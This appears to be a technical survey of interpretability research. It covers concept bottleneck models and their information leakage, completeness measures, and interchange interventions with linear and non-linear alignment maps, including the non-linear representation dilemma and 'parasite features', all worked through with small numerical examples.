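The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. It did on the birds, but joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues take the probes' higher concept errors as a reason to train with concepts from the start. However, the probes differ from g in size as well as training. A probe fits one linear layer, while g is an entire network, so a deeper probe might have done better.

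The low concept errors on birds are also weaker evidence than they look. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes to remove noise from the annotations. An encoder could therefore get every attribute right by recognising the species, without detecting attributes such as wing colour.

The main attraction of these models is that a person can correct a concept and see the prediction change. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

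### How concept scores leak

Suppose a model has to tell cars from lorries, which are equally common, using the single concept "has wheels". Both have wheels, so the true concept is always 1 and can't help distinguish them. But the encoder can give cars a score of 0.8 and lorries 0.9. Both scores mean "present" at the usual threshold of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A label layer that computes 100(c − 0.85) from the score c gets −5 for cars and +5 for lorries, or probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3% for "lorry". The model therefore classifies every vehicle correctly, using a difference in scores that is unrelated to whether the vehicle has wheels.

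This is *leakage*, and joint training encourages it. The scores have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.164 for the concept and 0.007 for the label, which total 0.171 if λ = 1. Giving every vehicle a score of 1 would reduce the concept loss to zero, but the label layer could then do no better than chance, for a loss of 0.693. The leaky solution has the lower total loss for any λ below about 4. A higher λ may reduce the leakage without eliminating it. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99, with a label layer ten times as steep, still give a lower total loss than scores of 1 for any λ below about 45.

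Interventions expose the leak. If a person corrects every score to its true value of 1, the label layer computes 15 each time and classifies every vehicle as a lorry, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. In a joint model that Koh and colleagues trained on the x-rays with λ = 0.01, replacing the model's concepts with the true ones also slightly increased its error.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) showed leakage by training models with only one concept each. If the score contained only information about the concept, no model should do much better than an oracle that predicts the label from the concept's true value. The jointly trained models had much lower error than the oracle, while the independent and sequential models had about the same error as the oracle.

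Researchers disagree about whether sequential training prevents leakage in general. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), it reduces leakage because the label doesn't influence the encoder. But an encoder's scores can still vary with the class by accident, and the label predictor can learn to use that variation. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) cites work by Mahinpei et al. (2021) in which sequential models leaked about as much as joint ones. The two findings are compatible, since accidental variation may be of little use in one score but adds up across a hundred.

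### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as excess mutual information. For concept i, the *concepts-task leakage* (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true value and H(y) the uncertainty about the label. In the example with the vehicles, it is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. *Interconcept leakage* (ICL) likewise compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

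Accuracy may not reveal leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models with the same λ on an artificial dataset. One passed probabilities to its label predictor, and the other passed logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. The models had nearly the same concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%) and label accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%). But when both were given the true concepts, the first matched the label accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts, while the second fell 30 percentage points below it.

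Koh and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off on the birds. Switching from logits to probabilities made interventions work better but raised the label error from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that probabilities made training harder. Another possible explanation is that logits had allowed more leakage.

A higher λ generally reduces leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage on artificial data fell steadily as λ rose. Parisini and colleagues also found that leakage fell, but it levelled off above zero, and training often failed once λ became too large.

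A model can have low measured leakage because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052. A *concept embedding model*, which gives the label predictor a vector for each concept instead of a number, had 0.098, and a third design, ProbCBM, had 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, had only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

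For concept embedding models, measured leakage also depends on whether one looks at the concept probabilities or the vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that more concept supervision removed leakage from the probabilities, while the vectors, which the label predictor uses, came to hold more information about other concepts. On the bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts from such a model causes almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little.

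A leakage test that uses a linear classifier can miss leakage that a nonlinear label predictor can use. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least correlated with the label and trains one linear classifier on their predicted scores and another on their true values. If the classifier trained on predicted scores does better, the scores have leaked information about the label. But suppose cars score 0.7 or 0.9 on a concept and lorries score 0.8. A linear classifier cannot separate them using this score, but a label predictor with a hidden layer can.

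The usual concept loss only requires the representation to predict the concept. As one remedy, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes "minimal" models, in which the concept must also predict the representation. This would penalise the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 in the example, because the true concept is the same for both.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

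*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on the bird photographs, performance fell more in models that limit leakage, such as independent ones, when he reduced the number of concepts. He considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when a person corrects its concepts. To encourage benign leakage, he proposes training models to predict the label well when all their concepts have been corrected.

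Parisini and colleagues agree that leaky models can respond well to corrections but don't accept this as proof of interpretability. For each concept, a concept embedding model has one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and both depend on the image. Correcting a concept selects one of these vectors, along with any extra information it carries. For example, the "has wheels" vector could differ between cars and lorries, so the label would remain correct after the intervention.

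This may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants accurate predictions, but anyone who wants to know what the model has represented would still be wrong to read that vector as "has wheels". Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions. That seems too strong, because if the scores are binary and nothing bypasses them, they completely determine the prediction, even if it is often wrong.

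### Changing the depth around the concepts

If the label predictor is too simple for its task, joint training can shift its computation into the encoder. For example, a linear label predictor cannot compute the label "exactly one of the two concepts is present" from the true concepts, but a deep encoder can produce the following scores.

| Concepts present | Scores | Sum of scores | Correct label |
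|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| One | (1, 0.4) or (0.4, 1) | 1.4 | Yes |
| Both | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the linear rule "yes if the sum is above 1.3" always gives the correct label. If the scores equaled the true concept values, the sums would be 0, 1 and 2, and the same rule would be right only when neither concept is present. The encoder has computed the exclusive-or and passed the result to the label predictor by distorting its scores. The linear label predictor, which researchers often choose because it is easy to interpret, makes the concepts harder to interpret here.

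Parisini and colleagues tested this by giving models with linear label predictors some tasks that were linear functions of the concepts and some that were not. Leakage was higher on the non-linear tasks for seven of nine model types. They didn't vary the label predictor, so the result doesn't show how much a deeper one would have helped.

Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor for x-rays with a linear layer. Accuracy before any intervention was similar, but correcting the concepts helped less with the linear layer. They could not explain this. Leakage cannot be the whole reason, because correction also helped less under independent training, where the label predictor learns from the true concepts. Perhaps the grade depends non-linearly on the concepts, and errors in the predicted concepts hide this until someone corrects them.

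Moreau and colleagues use a more flexible label predictor, a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* layer, which passes each concept score through its own learned curve and adds up the results. For binary concepts, this is no more powerful than a linear layer, since a straight line can match any curve at two points. The flexibility only helps when scores are graded, as their concept labels are. But it could also make a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 easier to exploit. They report the best trade-off between label accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the methods they compared, but the low leakage can't be attributed to the new layer alone, because their loss also penalises leakage.

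*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) varied the depth of a block that models how concepts depend on one another, from zero to five layers. Extra depth gave equal or worse performance, which the paper takes as support for the idea that networks encode concepts linearly. This support is weak because earlier layers may already have done the non-linear processing. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the concept scores kept the same meaning as the depth changed.

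A bottleneck can fail even when the backbone is frozen. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines recent models that fit a linear concept layer W₁ to a frozen vision model, then fit a linear label layer W₂ to the concept scores. With no activation function between them, the two layers amount to a single linear map.

Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet images even when the "concepts" were random strings or terms from Roman law. If the concept directions span every dimension of h, the label layer can undo W₁ exactly and reproduce any linear classifier. With fewer concepts, the layer loses information, but random directions may still keep enough to classify well.

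Tapli and colleagues try to fix this by adding a hidden ReLU layer to the concept encoder, which they say forces predictions to go through the concepts. But the encoder's last layer is still linear, so it merges with the label layer in the same way. With enough concepts, the model is then a linear classifier on the encoder's hidden layer. The concept set does influence that hidden layer, because they train it only to predict concept scores. This probably makes accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts, but the label layer can still use other information in the hidden layer.

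### Discovering concepts without labels

Concepts can also emerge during training without any labels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a network that predicts

F(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x),

where cᵢ(x) is the score for concept i and θᵢ(x) is that concept's weight for this particular input. Separate networks compute the scores and the weights. The loss is

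L_Y + λL_θ + ξL_R,

where L_R is the error in rebuilding x from its scores. A sparsity constraint encourages the network to describe each input with few concepts. L_θ is the size of the vector

∇F(x) − [θ₁(x)∇c₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)∇cₖ(x)],

which is small if the weights behave like the fixed coefficients of a linear model near x. Without this term, the network could set c₁(x) = 1 for every input and let θ₁(x) do all the work, which would explain nothing. In that case, ∇c₁(x) is zero, so L_θ equals the size of ∇F(x) and penalises the solution.

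This design fixes the number of concepts and how they combine, but not what they mean, so a person has to name them afterwards, as with a sparse autoencoder. In a digit classifier, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes and counted in favour of a 7. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list other possible encoders, such as distances to stored examples or filters designed by experts, but their digit example instead compares learned concepts with raw pixels. Ji and colleagues list five other ways to constrain the weights, including attention weights that add up to 1 and a rule that keeps exactly K of the weights.

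The learned concepts need not be ones that experts use. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to predict the ten x-ray concepts from a self-explaining network, the error was 0.676, almost the same as for an ordinary network (0.680).

*Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) uses "discovery" to mean choosing concepts from a fixed list written in words, with 211 for the birds and 4,505 for ImageNet. A frozen CLIP model scores each concept by the similarity between its text and the image. For each image, a learned gate switches each concept on or off, and a linear layer predicts the label from the scores that remain.

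With the larger of two CLIP backbones, the gates kept an average of only 13.4% of the bird concepts per image, yet accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.5%. This improvement does not establish that the gates picked out the relevant concepts. Each gate is computed from the whole image representation by its own linear layer, which learns from the species labels, so the pattern of open gates can carry information about the species regardless of what the concepts mean. The gates also make the classifier non-linear, where it would otherwise be a single linear map. This may account for some of the improvement, and a run with random words as concepts would help show how much. Panousis and colleagues compared models with and without gates on both backbones, but all of their concept scores were linear in the image representation.

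Concept layers for text usually start from a list as well. Moreau and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, for concepts that distinguish categories of news articles. Their first jointly trained bottleneck, which used text and an image, classified 98.1% of articles correctly, versus 98.5% for CLIP without a bottleneck. They also describe CT-CBM, a text classifier that keeps only the concepts its concept layer can detect reliably. During training, a side channel absorbs other useful information, and the designers then remove the channel. In such a model, the architecture can affect the list itself, because a concept that a simple layer fails to detect may be dropped even if a deeper layer would have detected it.

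Using a concept layer is harder in a language model that generates text, because the model has to predict the next word. Knowing that a passage is in French, about football and sarcastic does not determine whether the next word is "mais" or "et". The model has to get the missing information through leakage or an explicit side channel, and the more it relies on either, the less its named concepts explain its predictions.

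### How much do the concepts account for?

Leakage means that scores carry more than their concepts. *Completeness* measures whether the scores carry enough to reproduce a model's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it for a model that is already trained. Let s(x) be the concept scores, m a map from the scores back to activations, and R the layers that compute the output from those activations. Then

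completeness = (A − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance),

where A is the highest accuracy that R(m(s(x))) can reach with any m. If chance is 10%, the model's accuracy is 90% and the best m gives 82%, the completeness is 72/80 = 0.9.

If m can be any function, a single meaningless number can be complete. Suppose each activation is a number from 0 to 0.99 with two decimal places. We can join their digits into one number, so that (0.12, 0.34, 0.56) becomes 0.123456. The map m can recover the exact activations from this number, and R then gives its usual output. Completeness is therefore 1, even though the number doesn't measure any concept a person could name.

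Completeness can exceed 1 because the formula counts correct labels rather than agreement with the model. If every input has its own number, m can map that number to activations that make R predict the correct label. As long as R can predict every class, accuracy would be 100%, and completeness in the earlier example would be 90/80, or about 1.13.

Yeh and colleagues set small concept scores to zero and rescale the scores for each part of the input to length one. A single concept can then only be on or off, which rules out the version with one number. With two concepts, however, the ratio of their scores can take the place of that number.

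Completeness therefore depends on which functions m can be, just as Xu and colleagues' usable information depends on the probe family. Suppose h = (a, b), the correct label depends only on b, and the model always predicts it correctly. Let the concepts be "a is positive" and "a and b agree". Together they determine b, but recovering b from them is another exclusive-or problem. A linear m predicts at most 75% of the labels correctly, so its completeness is at most 0.5, while an m with two hidden units can reach 1.

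In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer network with 500 hidden units for m. When searching for new concepts, they train m together with the concept directions, so its architecture can affect which concepts they find as well as how complete those concepts appear. A linear m would favour concepts that can simply be added together to rebuild the activations, whereas a larger m could succeed with concepts that need much more decoding.

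## Can interventions settle whether a concept belongs to the model?

Probes and sparse autoencoders don't show whether the network uses a concept. Interventions test this directly by changing the concept and checking the output. However, we need a map to identify which part of h to change, and an expressive enough map can make almost any concept pass.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. The algorithm consists of variables, each computed from earlier ones. It describes the network if every change to one of its variables corresponds to a change inside the network that has the same effect on the output.

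One earlier example was the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The obvious algorithm sets u to +1 if the objects in the left pair match and −1 if they differ, sets v the same way for the right pair, and outputs "yes" if uv = 1. Suppose a network has a layer with two neurons, h = (u + v, u − v), and its later layers output "yes" if |h₁| > |h₂|. This network is always right, because h is (2, 0) or (−2, 0) when u and v are equal and (0, 2) or (0, −2) when they aren't.

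Neither neuron holds u alone. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that gives h new coordinates, and here a linear one separates the two variables:

φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (u, v).

To test whether the first new coordinate acts as u, we take a *base* input in which both pairs match and a *source* input in which neither pair does.

1. Map both representations to the new coordinates. The base goes from (2, 0) to (1, 1) and the source from (−2, 0) to (−1, −1).
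2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (−1, 1).
3. Map the result back, which gives h = (0, −2).
4. Run the later layers. They answer "no", because |h₁| is now smaller than |h₂|.

The same swap in the algorithm gives u = −1 and v = 1, so the algorithm also answers "no". The network passes this trial, although it answered "yes" to both original inputs. If we had swapped either neuron directly, the answer would have stayed "yes".

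This procedure is called an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's:

IIA = trials in which the outputs agree / all trials.

In this example, φ has an IIA of 100%, since it passes for all 16 combinations of base and source.

For a real network, researchers have to find φ, and *distributed alignment search* does this by training. The researchers first choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates to reserve for each variable. They then freeze the network and adjust φ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Finally, they measure IIA on held-out trials. The original version makes φ an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect h. This kind of map revealed the intermediate results in the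 relation-judging network.

φ is trained only on the network's output, whereas a probe is trained to predict concept labels. φ can still learn to control that output itself, because it also writes to h when it maps the coordinates back.

### A map that does the network's work

A circuit in the paper by Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. In the notation above, the layer is h = (u, uv). The second number is already the answer, and the output copies it. The first number encodes whether the left pair match, but later computation doesn't use it, so changing it doesn't affect the output.

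Now let

φ(h) = (h₁, h₁h₂).

Because u × uv = v, the new coordinates are again (u, v). On the four possible states, φ is its own inverse. With the same base and source as before, the swap again gives (−1, 1), which φ maps back to h = (−1, −1), and the output is "no". This φ passes every trial, so its IIA is 100%.

But this network never combines u with v at this point, because it has already computed the answer. Instead, φ multiplies them when it maps the coordinates back, then writes the product into the number that the output copies. If φ is linear, no choice of coordinate passes every trial.

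### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If φ can be any invertible function at each layer, then any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- One could number all the possible inputs. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
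- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that makes it the clear winner.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task correctly for every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable. They prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be unable to make some words the most likely, but earlier work found that this is rare in practice.

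The idea of the proof is easiest to see with four inputs and a one-variable algorithm. Each input has its own hidden state, so φ can relabel these states however we like. Let φ give the hidden state of input i the coordinates (i, i), where the first coordinate supposedly holds the variable and the second stands for everything else. Replacing the first coordinate of base i with that of source j gives (j, i). If i and j differ, no input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state φ maps to it.

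There are 12 such pairs, and we can identify both inputs from each, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer with the variable taken from j and the rest from i. We then pick a hidden state that no input produces and that makes the later layers give this answer. Infinitely many such states exist for each answer, because a small change to a state doesn't change the output when one output scores clearly highest. We can therefore give every pair its own state, which keeps φ invertible and makes every swap give the algorithm's answer.

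When an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare neurons to keep track of earlier swaps. The proof uses only the algorithm's answers, so φ is in effect a lookup table, and the network only needs to be able to produce each answer from a suitable state.

The fifth condition matters when i and j are the same, because the swap then changes nothing and the network's own output must already be correct. So the theorem does not cover untrained networks. But the other trials don't depend on this condition, so an untrained network could still get a high IIA on swaps between different inputs. Whether training can find such a φ, and whether it would work on unseen inputs, are empirical questions that the theorem doesn't answer.

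### Comparing three maps on one small network

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the relation-judging experiment. Each object was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. (Inputs like these do not strictly meet the first condition, although a computer can store only finitely many of them.) They compared three alignment maps:

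- the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are, with a search for the best neurons to swap;
- an orthogonal matrix;
- a *reversible network*, a non-linear network whose layers one can run exactly backwards, here with ten layers.

They also tested three algorithms. One computes u and v separately and then compares them. Another computes only u and does the rest in a single step. The last copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects.

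The identity map generally did worst. With an orthogonal map, IIA for the two algorithms that use equality was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with the reversible network it was nearly perfect in all three. From the orthogonal map alone, one might conclude that the network holds the results for each pair in its early layers and has lost or transformed them by the third. One possible explanation for the difference between the maps is that the third layer mostly holds the answer, as in the circuit with h = (u, uv), so that only a non-linear map can reconstruct the separate results.

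The reversible network also succeeded on an untrained network, which had not yet learned any algorithm. On the first layer, it reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with both u and v, in a task with only two possible answers. That was the best of five runs, and the two variables together took up all 16 coordinates of the layer. Simpler maps gradually caught up as the network was trained on the task.

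All three maps failed on the algorithm that copies the first object, with an IIA of around 50%. A perfect map may well exist, since further tests suggested that the hidden states still identify the first object. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their reversible network was too small to learn it. This map would have been harder to learn because, after a swap, it has to compare the source's first object with the base's second, whereas for the other algorithms it only has to combine two yes-or-no results.

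### Aligning an algorithm with models that can't do the task

The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was *indirect object identification*, in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then answers with the other name. If the giver in the source sentence is named first, swapping that sentence's value of the variable into the example should change the answer to "Kristi".

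Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a reversible network as the map, the researchers could still align the algorithm with every model, including the two that never learned it. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the representations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, making the information harder for φ to access.

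They then followed the largest model through its training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal matrix | Rises with the model's own accuracy and is close to perfect only at the end |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Close to perfect for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
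| Reversible network, 8 layers | Close to perfect at every step, including before training |

The dip may come from a phase in which the model predicts words mainly from their overall frequency, so that its hidden states have little effect on the output.

With the orthogonal map, but not the eight-layer one, IIA can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one with random weights, so a high score at the end of training is much better evidence about the model. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that such a score means the model represents the variable linearly, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the orthogonal map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may learn some of the task.

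The maps worked on held-out sentences with names from the training data, but IIA was low when the test sentences contained only new names. This makes sense if φ had learned which hidden states make the model output each name. To make an untrained model answer "Kristi", for example, φ has to find a hidden state that the random later layers happen to turn into that word, and this doesn't help it find the state for a new name.

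Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A linear φ may miss what the network encodes non-linearly, while an unrestricted φ can find anything, and there is no principled way to choose a φ in between. They compare this to the earlier dispute over how complex a probe should be. They advise using a linear map if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

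### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a new version of an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against simple accounts of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. If the system's states only have to match the computation's states, almost any system implements almost any computation. A common reply was that the match must also preserve causes and effects, including what would have happened if things had been different. Interchange interventions test for this, but the theorem shows that the problem remains.

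Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible φ aligns the two, however contrived φ is, because φ gives real control. We can set one variable, leave the others alone and get the output that the algorithm gives. They argue that if we only care about one fixed behaviour of one network, it is hard to see what more we could require. On this view, the circuit with h = (u, uv) implements the algorithm that compares u with v.

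They argue that such an alignment may lack explanatory value. Researchers usually observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict what it will do with other inputs, or after further training. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child uses the algorithm, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell "up" from "down". A φ that works as a lookup table supports no such prediction, because it has no entries for arrows.

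Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a language model. This helped them predict how well the model would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira rather than Canadian dollars.

This requirement would reject the maps that failed on new names, but not every map that does computation in place of the network. In the circuit with h = (u, uv), φ is a simple multiplication rather than a lookup table. As long as the network computes u and uv correctly for arrows, φ will also pass every trial with arrows. As with probes, generalisation is good evidence that a map hasn't memorised its answers, but not that it does no computation of its own.

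Geiger and colleagues may also underestimate how easily researchers can learn these maps. They write that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn them. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the reversible networks came close to perfect for the algorithms based on equality and the one with names.

They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, which gives some support to linear maps. However, they also point out that much research assumes from the start that a linear map will find the variable if it is there. The lack of non-linear cases may therefore partly reflect how few people have looked for them.

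### Non-linear maps on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) gives researchers a common way to compare such maps. In one of its two parts, researchers submit a map and the coordinates that supposedly hold a given variable, and the organisers measure IIA on private test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov et al., 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Hirlimann and co-workers entered the part on maps with two non-linear extensions of distributed alignment search. One passes the new coordinates through tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small network with a hidden layer, but only during training.

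The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B. The first three variables are attributes of a city, and the aim is to change one without changing the others. "Carry" is whether an addition requires carrying a one, and "position" is where the correct option appears in a multiple-choice question. Each score is the average IIA in per cent over layers and sets of trials, with the best layer in brackets.

| What researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Position |
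|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| Orthogonal map | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Map with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) | – |
| Map with extra network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | – | 81 (94) |

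The non-linear methods raised the average by 8 to 12 points for the attributes of cities. The tanh version made no real difference for the carry. The extra network's four-point gain for the position is less certain, because the private test set has only 50 questions. On average, SAE latents did worse than plain neurons for all five variables, so a dictionary that reconstructs h well isn't necessarily a good set of coordinates for interventions.

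The gains do not prove that Llama stores these attributes non-linearly. The extra network is much more expressive than tanh alone, yet the two methods scored almost the same on cities. Since the extra network operates only during training, some of its advantage over the orthogonal map may come from better training rather than a more powerful final map. Arad and colleagues themselves warn that an expressive map could learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

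The benchmark alone can't settle whether a concept belongs to the model. It includes only models that already solve a task at least 75% of the time, so there are no untrained models for comparison. One version of the task with Juana and Kristi uses new names in its private test sentences, the kind of test that Sutter and colleagues' maps failed, but Hirlimann and co-workers did not enter that task.

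### Keeping each concept in its own block

Another approach restricts which coordinates φ may mix, rather than how complicated it may be. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from methods that give each concept a *block* of several coordinates. Under certain assumptions, some of these methods are *block-identifiable*, meaning that independent fits recover the same blocks, up to their order, but can use different coordinates within each block. For example, two fits might both have a block for colour, with one using hue and brightness and the other using amounts of red and blue. Zaghw et al. ask whether an intervention on the block means the same thing in both fits.

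Zaghw and colleagues assume that each high-level concept depends on only one block and that interventions set whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction of this kind if and only if it consists of an invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of compatible coordinates. This holds as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept.

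Their example of a forbidden change is another exclusive-or. Take two concepts, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and let the new coordinates be

y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y₂ = x₂,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or. In the old coordinates, we can set x₁ to 0. In the new ones, the same intervention means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, which is no longer a fixed setting. Reading x₁ also now requires both coordinates, so the two concepts can't have separate blocks.

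Apart from the notation and the order of the coordinates, this is the same change that φ makes in the circuit with h = (u, uv). In both papers, all the predicted effects of interventions remain correct if we translate the interventions along with the coordinates. Geiger and colleagues regard that as enough for implementation, but Zaghw and colleagues think something important has been lost, because a concept no longer has its own place in the representation.

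Their boundary also allows some non-linear maps and forbids some linear ones. A map can bend the coordinates within a block by any amount, which would suit a concept such as the day of the week, whose values lie on a circle. But a rotation that mixes two blocks is forbidden, even though it is linear. Any forbidden change must break at least one abstraction, but not necessarily the one we care about.

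The theorem only helps once we have the right blocks. It doesn't find them or show that the network's later layers use them. Methods for finding blocks need their own assumptions, such as statistical independence between the blocks. Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on synthetic data with *additive autoencoders*, whose decoders add up a separate contribution from each block. They transferred edits between independently trained models, using a fitted map for each block, and the edits had approximately the same effects on the concepts.

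### What each restriction buys

| Restriction | What it buys | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| φ is the identity | φ computes nothing, so only the choice of neurons can mislead | Each variable has neurons of its own |
| φ is orthogonal | φ cannot multiply variables together | Each variable occupies a linear subspace |
| φ is a small reversible network | The search can find some non-linear encodings | We know how much computation φ should be allowed |
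| φ must work on new kinds of input | Memorised answers fail | We know which inputs the algorithm should cover, and the network handles them |
| φ must not mix blocks | Encodings within a block can take any shape | We already know the blocks |

These restrictions on φ can lead to different conclusions about the same network. For h = (u, uv), φ fails if it must be orthogonal or must keep each neuron as a separate block. A φ that is a reversible network could easily learn the multiplication and would still work on new objects. An IIA of 100% alone would show that the network and φ together behave like the algorithm, but not which of them compares u with v.

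Attributing the comparison to the network therefore requires a reason to think that φ could not have made it. In this example, restricting φ to an orthogonal matrix provides a fairly good reason, because making the comparison requires multiplying inputs together, which an orthogonal matrix cannot do. The restriction is less reassuring in a large model, where the later layers are non-linear and φ can choose among thousands of directions in which to change their input.

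## Is a linear alignment map safe from spurious concepts?

A linear alignment map can read one direction of h and write to another, even though it cannot multiply variables together. If the first direction separates the inputs and the second controls the output, φ can connect the two directions even if the network never does.

### Making gender control the verb

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) call such a connection a *parasite feature*. Several of them had also proved the theorem about unrestricted maps. Their main example is a rule that English doesn't have, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are".

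Suppose a layer holds h = (g, n). Gender g is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and number n is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The later layers choose the verb from n alone. "Man" is then (−1, −1), "woman" is (1, −1) and "women" is (1, 1). Now let

φ(h) = (h₁, h₂ − h₁).

This map is linear, and we can undo it by adding the first coordinate back to the second. We use "man" as the base and "woman" as the source.

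1. Map both to the new coordinates, which gives (−1, 0) for the base and (1, −2) for the source.
2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 0).
3. Map the result back, which gives h = (1, 1).
4. Run the later layers. They choose "are", because n is now 1.

The made-up rule also predicts "are". If we swap the other way, from "man" into "woman", we get (−1, −3) and the verb "is", again as predicted. But the network has no such rule. φ adds the change in gender to n when it maps the coordinates back.

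Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs, here gender, the *discriminative direction*. The direction that controls the output, here number, is the *steering direction*. The later layers don't use g in this example, but a real network might use gender elsewhere, for instance to choose between "he" and "she".

### When a linear map can do this

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature under three conditions:

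- There is a steering direction. Moving h far enough one way along it produces one output, and moving it far enough the other way produces the other.
- There is a discriminative direction. Inputs with the concept lie on one side and inputs without it on the other, with a gap between them.
- The groups are sufficiently separated. The two directions are not parallel, and a single multiplier can make swaps between groups cross the steering threshold without making swaps within a group cross it.

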